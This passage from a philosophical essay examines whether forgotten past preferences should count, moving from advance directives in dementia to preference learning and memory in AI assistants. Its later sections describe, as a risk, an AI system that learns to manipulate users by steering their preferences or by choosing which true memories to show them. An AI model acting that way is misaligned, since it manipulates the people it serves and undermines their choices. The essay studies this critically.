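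Her argument is more convincing for dolls than for projects. Franklin-Hall imagines someone destroying the manuscript of a man's last book after dementia has made him forget it. Most people would probably say that this harms him, even though he will never miss it. But it is easier to believe that he has an interest in the manuscript than that Margo has an interest in dying, because keeping the manuscript doesn't take away anything he enjoys now.

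The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thought both sides had overlooked how much many patients can still do. *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999) opens with the neuropsychologist A. R. Luria's remark that a man "does not consist of memory alone". In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she points out that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and acting on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may firmly believe that helping others is good but be too confused to work out how to do it. Dworkin would let her earlier wishes prevail because she cannot run her own life, whereas Jaworska would follow her present values and have her carers help her act on them.

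In Jaworska's sense, a person who values something wants it, can give some account of why it is good, and thinks it would be a mistake to stop valuing it. Margo probably still has values if she would be ashamed of having been rude to her carer and could say why, but merely liking being outdoors is not enough. According to Franklin-Hall, Jaworska later lowered the threshold to caring, a lasting emotional attachment that need not involve any judgment about what is good.

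Even for a patient below that threshold, Jaworska doubts that the earlier wish to die should always be followed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient's survival is at stake now. Her argument seems right if the earlier Margo cared about how her life went as a whole, but it would not persuade someone who thinks a bad ending can ruin everything before it.

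Although philosophers still disagreed, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may, under strict conditions, carry out a written request for euthanasia from someone who has since lost competence through dementia. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) describes the verdict as a provisional end to the legal debate.

### Losing a value without rejecting it

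Franklin-Hall starts with cases where nobody's life is at stake. In one, Ms. Bell used to care a great deal about keeping certain heirlooms in the family, but she now has fairly advanced dementia and joyfully gives them away to neighbors. Suppose she stops caring about the heirlooms at 85 but still cares about making people happy, and at 88 no longer cares about anything. On Jaworska's later view, her old wish would stop mattering at 85 and matter again at 88. Franklin-Hall finds this strange, particularly since Ms. Bell's daughter could foresee the change when her mother is 85 and would apparently have to let the heirlooms go anyway.

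He proposes to consider each value separately, in what he calls the Revision Model. When competent people change their values, we normally go by the new ones, because we assume they have changed their minds. This makes sense only if the person is answerable for the change, meaning that she can understand why she held the old value and could reasonably be asked why she gave it up. If dementia has destroyed that understanding, she hasn't revised the value. It remains her last considered judgment and still counts toward her good, along with whatever she cares about now. Ms. Bell therefore has an interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family and another in the pleasure of giving. Her daughter might let her give away some things and keep the ones that mattered most.

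Memory matters little in this model. Franklin-Hall imagines a woman with "Hollywood amnesia", who forgets her whole past after an accident but can think as well as ever. Her former values don't bind anyone, because she can still consider the reasons behind them if someone tells her what they were. A man with dementia, by contrast, might remember that he used to insist on privacy but no longer be able to see why anyone would.

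Some lost values no longer need to be honored. If someone loved city life because of how it made her feel, and it no longer makes her feel that way, nobody needs to keep her in the city. Franklin-Hall would also discount values based on mistaken predictions about dementia.

When an old value conflicts with a present one, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person just before her illness and asking what she would want. This earlier self observes her present self, sympathizes with what that self cares about, and knows that she will soon be in the same position. He accepts that this gives the earlier perspective a certain priority, but argues that only the unimpaired person can consider both perspectives. He doesn't claim that his model settles cases like Margo's, where other moral considerations may apply.

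### If Margo remembered

Asking what Margo would want if she remembered everything resembles the substituted judgment test that courts already use. Under that test, a person deciding for a patient tries to work out what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances if she were competent. Dworkin thought such guesses could help show what was in a patient's interests but lacked the authority of a decision she had actually made. On his view, then, what Margo would want if she remembered everything could not cancel her directive. Such guesses could matter more for the great majority of patients, who never made a directive.

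Perfect recall would not make Margo competent, since she might remember every sentence of her directive and still be unable to understand it. To learn anything from the question, we also have to imagine that she understands what she remembers. She would then resemble Franklin-Hall's unimpaired observer, except that she would have lived the contented days that the observer watches from outside.

Remembering could lead Margo to reaffirm the directive. Suppose she nursed her father through the same disease for six years and decided that she didn't want her own life to end like his. She has now forgotten those years and lost the conviction she drew from them. If she regained the memory and the conviction, she might ask her doctors to withhold the antibiotics.

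However, she would also remember two years of cheerful days with dementia, which she had not yet lived through when she signed. Their effect would depend on why she signed. If she expected to be miserable, she would learn that she was wrong. If she objected to ending her life in that condition however pleasant it felt, she would already have allowed for the cheerful days, and they would give her no reason to change her mind. The memories might still change it if, for example, she discovered that depending on her carer had not felt degrading.

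She would also recall how the illness began. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* notes that Dworkin leaves out the early stages, which often bring confusion, anxiety and fear. If she judged the whole illness by its worst moments, as people tend to judge painful episodes, months of fear could outweigh two good years.

Alzheimer's disease makes it hard to form new memories, so many of Margo's cheerful days may have left no lasting trace. If perfect recall only recovers memories that were once stored, she would get back nearly all her reasons for signing and few of the days that count against them. A test that appears neutral between the earlier and the later Margo could then favor the earlier one. If perfect recall restores everything she lived through, she would have both the reasons and the days.

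Some philosophers object that the Margo with dementia may not be the person who signed the directive. On their view, a person survives only as long as enough psychological connections, such as memories, link her to her past. If dementia has broken these connections, the woman who signed was somebody else and had no right to decide for Margo. Dworkin thought people do survive dementia, and accepted that many of his conclusions would fail if they did not. Perfect recall would restore the missing connections, so a Margo who remembered everything would certainly be the woman who signed. But this gives doctors no new reason to treat the actual Margo as that woman.

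### Remembering a wish and having it again

Margo could remember why she signed the directive but no longer feel attached to those reasons, or remembering could bring back her old conviction. People often don't distinguish these two possibilities when they ask what someone would want if she remembered.

Dresser and Jaworska base a patient's interests on what she can now enjoy, care about or value, so recall would matter to them only if it brought back her conviction. Dworkin requires only a decision that she made while competent and never took back, which a written record can preserve even if she has lost both the memory and the conviction. Franklin-Hall requires that she once held the value and has since lost the ability to understand it. If recall restored her understanding but not her attachment to the value, she would become answerable for the change, and on his model the old value would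 no longer bind her.

Similar disagreements arise over ordinary wishes that have faded. Richard Brandt, whose test for desires relied on vivid recall, imagined a six-year-old who decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. By fifty, he hates the idea. It seems absurd that he should ride it anyway for the boy's sake. Remembering his old excitement would give him a reason to ride only if it revived the wish, as with David and the music festival. The reason would then come from what he wants at fifty.

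Derek Parfit discussed a harder example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When he was young, he strongly wanted to be a poet. Many wishes depend on a condition, such as still wanting the thing when the time comes, or enjoying it, and they lapse if the condition isn't met. Parfit said his wish had no such condition, but he found it hard to believe that it gave him a reason to write poems when he no longer wanted to.

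Franklin-Hall sets out some odd consequences of counting past desires equally with present ones. People would have to make sacrifices for things they no longer want, and they would have more reason to satisfy a desire the longer they had held it, so it would be imprudent not to keep track of how long they had wanted each thing. Perfect recall would provide this record. But a man who remembers that he wanted to be a poet for eleven years and four months seems to have no more reason to write a poem than one who has lost count.

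Parfit treated desires based on judgments of value differently. He thought that someone who changes her fundamental values must believe that her new ones are better justified, so she will treat the old ones as she treats beliefs she has given up. Nora can say this about her faith, but Margo can't say it about her directive because she never came to think that her reasons for it were bad. Parfit's argument therefore gives Nora grounds for ignoring her former values, but it doesn't give Margo's doctors grounds for ignoring Margo's.

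### Bykvist's two lives

Philosophers who think that a person's preferences determine what is good for her face a further problem, because those preferences may depend on how she lives. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, represents the problem with numbers that are positive if the person likes a life, negative if she dislikes it, and zero if she is indifferent to it.

| The life she actually leads | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
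|---|---|---|
| Life A | 0 | −2 |
| Life B | 8 | 6 |

A person might prefer life A to life B whichever she led, yet be indifferent to A if she led it and like B if she led B. Two plausible principles then contradict each other. One is that a life is better for someone if she would prefer it whichever life she led, which makes A better for her. The other is that a life is good for someone if she would like it while leading it. By that principle B would be good for her and A would not, so A can't be better.

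Bykvist keeps the principle about liking one's life and gives up the one about preferences. He concludes that how a person would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. He doubts that better information would remove such conflicts, because what an informed person wants still depends on her psychology, and the two lives may give her very different characters. Information would help in some cases. For example, a bachelor who learned that he would dislike being married might stop wanting to marry, if he wanted it only on condition that he would go on wanting it. But ideals don't depend on that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he becomes a dishonest man who no longer cares about honesty.

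If Margo's directive expressed an ideal of this kind, it does not lose its authority simply because she stops caring. Bykvist gives priority to the attitudes of the person living the life, but he assumes that those attitudes stay constant throughout each life. Margo's changed, and she was living the same life when she signed the directive, so his view does not clearly favor her present contentment over her earlier wishes.

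In a 2003 paper that Franklin-Hall describes, Bykvist argued that it would be unfair to count a person's earlier desire about a later period of life if it conflicts with what they want for that period when it comes, just as it would be unfair to let one person's preferences decide how another lives. The earlier desires of someone who is now dead or in a coma could still count, because that person has no conflicting present desires. Franklin-Hall is unsure whether Bykvist would apply this to people who are no longer competent. If he would, and if Margo now wants to go on living, her earlier wish to die would not count, whether or not she could remember it.

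### Giving past selves a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would sometimes count past values even when the person has rejected them. He summarizes his view in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). After a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, which could change what he valued, he came to think that he should treat himself as a group of past, present and future selves. His present self, which makes decisions for the group, must give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, and perhaps to past selves if their sacrifices put it where it is today.

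Suppose Ruth worked overtime for ten years to buy a house by the lake because she wanted to grow old there. She is now 60, owns the house, and would rather sell it and live in the city. She expects to keep this preference. Her past, present and future selves value the two options as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Weight | Keep the house | Sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past Ruth | 0.2 | 9 | 2 |
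| Present Ruth | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Future Ruth | 0.3 | 4 | 7 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.0 | 6.0 |

She should sell. If past Ruth had a weight of 0.4 and the other two shared the remaining 0.6, she should keep the house, because keeping it would score 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.0 and selling it would score 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.0. The two options score equally when past Ruth's weight is 0.3. Pettigrew acknowledges in his post that the obligations he describes leave a lot of room in setting the weights, so Ruth can't use the theory to decide whether 0.2 or 0.4 is correct. She also has to assume that a 9 meant as much to her at 35 as it would now.

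Perfect recall could help Ruth decide how much weight to give her past wish. She may have forgotten how tired she was during those ten years, and remembering might convince her that she owes her past self more. Or she may remember that she liked the night shifts and gave up very little. Pettigrew's argument requires only that past Ruth had the wish and made sacrifices that benefit her now. She could learn this from an old diary and would not have to feel the wish again.

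If she did feel it again, present Ruth's scores would change. Suppose past Ruth's weight stays at 0.2, but remembering revives so much of her love for the lake that present Ruth now gives keeping the house an 8 and selling it a 5. Keeping it then scores 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.0, and selling it scores 5.0. She keeps the house because of what she wants now. If she also raised past Ruth's weight because the wish had come back, she would be counting the same feeling twice.

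Pettigrew's proposal is harder to apply to Margo, partly because somebody else has to choose for her. Her earlier self may well have made sacrifices, such as saving the money that now pays for her carer. If so, the present Margo owes her some gratitude. That could be a good reason to finish a project she left behind or to keep her heirlooms in the family, but it is hard to believe that gratitude for her savings could require the present Margo to die of pneumonia.

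## Stated preferences as fixed data in surveys, economics and AI

Pettigrew thinks Ruth should weigh what she wanted at 35 against what she wants at 60. Most organizations that collect people's preferences treat them as fixed data. They ask once, record the ranking, and use it as the target for a policy or a product, regardless of what the person had in mind that day. This is cheap, and it takes people at their word. But if people construct preferences from what they can recall, the recorded answer depends partly on what they failed to think of.

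### Reminders in valuation surveys

Governments sometimes need to value things that have no market price. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31. The economists multiplied this by roughly 91 million households to estimate a loss of $2.8 billion.

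Critics of surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment doubted that respondents had considered what else they needed the money for. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which advised the US government on these surveys, recommended that interviewers remind respondents that paying would leave them less to spend on other things, and that other, undamaged places existed. People already know that they have a budget, so the first reminder is a small, practical version of recall, in which a researcher brings a known fact to mind before recording a preference.

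Reminding survey respondents of their budgets may not change their answers much. In 1994 John Loomis and colleagues asked people in Oregon what they would pay to protect old-growth forests from fire, and found no statistically significant difference between the amounts stated by those who received reminders and those who didn't. But a sentence about budgets is a weak prompt. A respondent who could remember every bill she paid last year, and a donation she later regretted, might give a different figure.

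The panel also recommended averaging answers from separate samples surveyed at different times, to reduce noise. This helps if answers vary with the news, but it can't correct for something nearly everyone forgets, because the average would contain the same omission.

### Correcting choices for error

Behavioral economists have found many cases where people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Some economists therefore propose working out what a person would choose if she made no errors, and treating that as her real preference.

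Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed corrections of this kind for medical decisions. Suppose a patient finds living with a bad back as good as having an operation with a 90% chance of curing her and a 10% chance of killing her. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the usual method gives life with a bad back a value of 0.9. But a widely used estimate from experiments implies that people treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%. An analyst who corrected for this alone would record 0.71. A doctor relying on the corrected figure would recommend an operation with an 80% chance of success, although the patient implied she would refuse it.

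Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) objected that such corrections assume a perfectly rational person inside the actual one, whose preferences would become visible if we removed the errors. They saw no reason to believe in this inner person. One of their examples comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who described a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. A customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. Even if we imagine her with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, we can't tell which dessert she would choose. She may not have made a mistake, and may just want cake more when she sees it first.

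Thaler and Sunstein joke in *Nudge* (2008) that the person in economics textbooks has Einstein's mind, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. Perfect recall would give someone only the memory. The objection still applies to such a person if we expect remembering to uncover a single ranking that was there all along, because the customer could remember every dessert she has eaten and still want whichever one is in front.

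It is much weaker when forgetting has caused a particular mistake. Ruth overestimated the chance of a dry day at the lake because she had forgotten the rain. We can correct that estimate without assuming that a more rational Ruth exists inside her, because Ruth would accept the correction herself. The patient, however, might understand the probabilities perfectly and still reject the correction, saying that she won't risk her life on an 80% chance.

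### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a far more ambitious correction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was considering what goal to give an AI system much more capable than people, and thought it would be dangerous to give it anyone's present wishes. In his example, you want a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and you decide to take box A because you guess the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in another sense you want box B, and he called this your "volition".

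Roughly, he wanted the system to act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should act only where those wishes agreed, and it should extrapolate and interpret them as people would want.

Perfect recall would satisfy only part of the first condition, because you would find the diamond only if you had once known which box it was in. It would not make anyone think faster. It might show people how far they fall short of who they wish to be, without bringing them any closer. Nor would it help people grow up further together, because each person would remember only their own past.

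Perfect recall also might not produce agreement, since two relatives could each remember an old quarrel perfectly and disagree more than before. Even one person's results might conflict if the order of recall mattered, as Carlsmith suspects, or if different versions of the person had to vote on the matter. And some people, such as those who would rather have suffered for longer than remember the pain, would presumably not want to be extrapolated in this way.

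Perfect recall does better on what Yudkowsky called distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. She would readily agree to a wish at a short distance once she heard the explanation, but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible. A wish based on Ruth's own holidays is close to her, because someone could explain it by showing her the photographs.

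### One model of what a person wants

AI developers work with much simpler targets. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a second model to predict these judgments. The developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Each comparison enters the data once, with no note of what the person was thinking about.

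The usual formula for learning preferences from choices treats inconsistency as noise. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's worth to the person and β measures how reliably she chooses the better one. Suppose Ruth picks the lake over the city on six days out of ten. The odds are 6 to 4, so with β set to 1, the lake is worth ln(1.5), or about 0.41, more to her than the city, which is a weak preference. But suppose she remembers the bright evenings on six of the days and the rain on the other four, and each time has a 99% chance of choosing accordingly. Then the difference is ln(99), or about 4.6, in the lake's favor on six days and in the city's favor on four. A developer who fitted one number to all ten choices would conclude that Ruth hardly cares, even though she has a strong preference every day.

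Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, criticized the assumption that preferences stay fixed while AI systems learn them. Recommendations change what people do, which in turn changes what they like, so a system can alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. They called for a new field to study how this happens, and cited a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behavior alone. Inferring both also requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake. Ruth, for instance, may have chosen the lake because she forgot the rain or because she doesn't mind it, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

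Franklin and colleagues also argued that idealized preferences, such as those a person would have with full information and time to think, depend on her preferences about her own preferences. Some people feel that they want things most truly when they are calm, and others when they are carried away. By the same reasoning, using perfect recall to test a person's preferences assumes that she wants memory to decide them.

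Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed the criticism mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models score every action with a fixed reward function, but in theirs the function depends on the person's state of mind, which can change and which the AI system can influence. They imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want nothing else if he came to believe them. The first exposure scores −100 by his present standards, and each later one scores +100 by the standards he then has. The total after three exposures is +100, so a system that maximizes this total will convert him.

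They compared eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Rule | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's, at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's, at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person's, at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The one they would have had without the AI system | Gives up on helping them improve on it |
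| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's, for the next step only | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | One that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every one the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition among the privileged rules, and the preferences of a person with perfect recall would belong there too. But choosing the right evaluation would not be enough. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though it made him unhappy.

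In their model, a state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so reminding someone of a forgotten event counts as influence if it changes how she evaluates her options. Under the constrained rule, an assistant could not tell Ruth about the 13 wet days unless she would have remembered them anyway. The rule would protect Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would also leave Ruth's mistake uncorrected, because her forgetting counts as part of her natural development.

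In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further and questioned whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They argued that matching one person's preferences assumes that these are static, complete and independent of context, whereas people construct them from reasons and values. They proposed that a general-purpose AI assistant instead follow the standards of a good assistant. A good human assistant sometimes mentions what her employer has forgotten, so these standards leave room for reminders, which a recorded ranking of preferences does not include.

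### Answers that change between sessions

Later work measured how stable such answers are. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

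When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and they wavered more on pairs that were close calls by their own standards. Models trained on one person's answers were worse at predicting that person's other answers if the person was unstable. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both.

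Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have discovered what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from discovery, but that the choices alone can't show which it was. Memory could help, since a participant who remembered rushing through the third session to catch a train would know which answers to discard.

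The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients from side to side so that people would not recognize a repeated pair. The study therefore measures how people answer when they can't recall their earlier answers. If they could, they would probably be more consistent, but the experiments with altered surveys suggest that this would be partly because they were sticking to earlier answers, right or wrong. The study also lasted only days and asked laypeople about invented patients. Over years people might change much more, and doctors might change less.

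### Rules for changing what people want

If AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, developers might limit that influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026) proposed five limits in *Constructive Alignment*. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values. She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it. The system should not change her preferences too much or too fast, compared with some baseline. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. And when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

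The limits on the amount of change and on factual error restrict reminders very differently. Recalling the weather reversed three of Ruth's six ranked pairs. If designers allowed an assistant to reverse at most one pair a day, it would have to withhold some of the weather record and reveal it over several days. The limit on error only forbids making her beliefs less accurate. The full record would move her estimate of a dry day from 0.7 to the correct 0.38, so the assistant could show it. If it mentioned only two more bright evenings and her estimate rose to 0.8, it would break this limit, even though both evenings happened.

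Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open but suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. For Ruth it might be a friend who had kept a diary, and by that baseline the full record would not count as excessive influence. What counts as excessive therefore depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Their paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) changed when feedback is given on the advice AI assistants offer shoppers. If people rate the advice immediately, a model can earn high ratings by making a product sound better than it is. The researchers instead trained models on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of what happened next, such as the product lacking a feature the shopper wanted. In a study with human participants, these models helped people more than models trained on immediate ratings.

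Hindsight supplies new information, which perfect recall would not, but it also depends on memory. A shopper who rates a television after a month can say whether it has the feature, but if she rates a whole month of conversations with an assistant, she may judge them by the worst and the last. Carroll and colleagues also warn that people judging at the end use whatever preferences the system has given them, so a converted Bob would give excellent ratings.

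### When the assistant remembers and the user doesn't

Many AI assistants now keep records of what their users have told them. Suppose that after each of three summer holidays at a lake, Ruth told her assistant she wanted to go back. The third time, she added that her son only really talks to her there on wet afternoons. In February she asks the assistant to book a city trip instead, because it always rains at the lake. She has forgotten her remark about her son, but the assistant has a record of it.

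Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, describe a memory system that keeps the original text of past conversations, because summaries lose details that may matter later. The system would therefore preserve Ruth's remark word for word. But for one test, they instruct the language model to use "the MOST RECENT preference" if preferences have evolved. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, similarly test whether assistants can identify the currently valid preference, and count it as a failure if the assistant follows one that the user has since replaced.

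The rule is reasonable in these tests because the researchers wrote the users' histories and decided that the users' preferences had changed. Nobody has decided that about Ruth, who may have changed her mind about the lake or forgotten why she liked it.

Other rules would give other answers. If each of her four statements counts equally, the lake wins three to one. If the assistant keeps a running estimate that moves halfway toward each new statement, as Ruth did with the cafés, the lake and the city tie. Her statements don't determine which rule is correct. The latest statement is often good evidence, especially about facts such as an address, and it's probably the best predictor of what Ruth will say tomorrow. But whether an assistant should try to satisfy the preference she will state tomorrow is a question about values, which developers answer when they write a rule favoring the latest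 statement into their instructions.

The best argument for their answer is that Ruth is a competent adult and the holiday is hers. As Dworkin held, a competent person can cancel her own earlier decisions. An assistant that silently booked the lake would overrule Ruth because of something she doesn't remember saying. It would also assume that a wish stated more often is stronger, when she may have repeated herself only because the assistant kept asking.

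Following the whole record also risks bringing back old mistakes along with old preferences. When Xiang and colleagues put a false belief from a user's past in front of factual questions, one model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. If Ruth once believed that the lake had lifeguards, an assistant might keep planning as if it did.

However, following Ruth's latest request without comment doesn't fully respect her authority either. She never decided that her son's conversations mattered less than the weather. Like Franklin-Hall's woman with Hollywood amnesia, she could still weigh her former reasons if someone told her about them, which the assistant can do.

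Better records of preferences would help it recognize when to do so. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, criticize systems that overwrite old entries. Their system records the evidence for each preference, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request. It doesn't record an order of oat milk for one delivery, for example, as a lasting preference. But none of the three labels quite fits Ruth's remark about her son. She hasn't retracted it, and calling it superseded would suggest that she had thought it over. The system would need a fourth label to mark reasons that the user may have forgotten when she made her latest request.

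### Showing the record and asking again

The assistant could say that it can book the city trip, but that in August Ruth wrote that her son talks to her on wet afternoons at the lake, and ask whether that changes anything. If she still wants the city, the assistant books it. This leaves the decision with her and reminds her of her own reason for choosing the lake. It also meets Shemmer's condition that an advisor be able to justify the advice, since she can read what she wrote.

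Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built a test around the burden of repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations. Over 99 sessions, four simulated users reveal how they want an assistant to treat them, and each changes five of those preferences after something goes wrong. For instance, a user might insist on approving every message after the assistant sends one too early.

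The new preference counts as correct in the test, and an assistant should usually obey it. But a real user who makes such a rule may be thinking of one bad message and none of the 200 good ones, like the commuter who remembers only his worst missed train. Pointing this out at once would be very annoying, but the assistant might reasonably do so after a month if the user complained about having to approve everything. For most choices, such as lunch, it should say nothing. Speaking up is most justified when a choice is expensive or hard to reverse and the forgotten entry contains a relevant reason.

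Asking again also gives considerable power to whoever selects the reminders. Ruth's record contains 8 dry days and 13 wet ones, so an assistant could find three true memories in favor of either holiday. If its owner earned a commission on lake houses, it could mention the three best evenings without lying. Even if nobody intended this, a system trained to maximize bookings or satisfaction might learn which memories lead people to say yes, much as the system in Bob's case learns to convert him. Ruth would find the selection hard to detect, because she would recognize every memory as hers and could not know which ones were missing.

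As safeguards, the assistant could show how many days of each kind there were before describing any of them, include entries on both sides, quote Ruth's own words with their dates, and let her search the rest. Even a balanced reminder can still influence her. Telling her "You said this in August" might strengthen an old preference, as "you chose it" did with the holiday destinations. It would be better to show her the reason she gave than to remind her that she once decided.

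Privacy limits all of this, because a record good enough to remind Ruth of what her son said also contains what he said, and he never agreed to its being kept. Other people might see it through a theft, a court order or a shared screen. Cost will not discourage companies from keeping such records, since the memory that Lin and colleagues built for each user took up less than 3.4 megabytes. Deleting an entry may also remove less than a user expects. Lu and colleagues train their system to note only the topic of a retracted preference, but the original conversation stays in the log the system works from.

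Ruth may also not want to be reminded. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and an assistant could ask about these in advance. Ruth might want to hear about forgotten reasons when she plans a holiday, but never about her divorce. That instruction would itself be a stated preference, given on one day with certain things in mind, and she may have forgotten it in a few years. The assistant would then be keeping silent about the divorce because of a request she no longer remembers making. It could occasionally mention that the instruction exists, without repeating what it covers, and let her decide whether to look at it.
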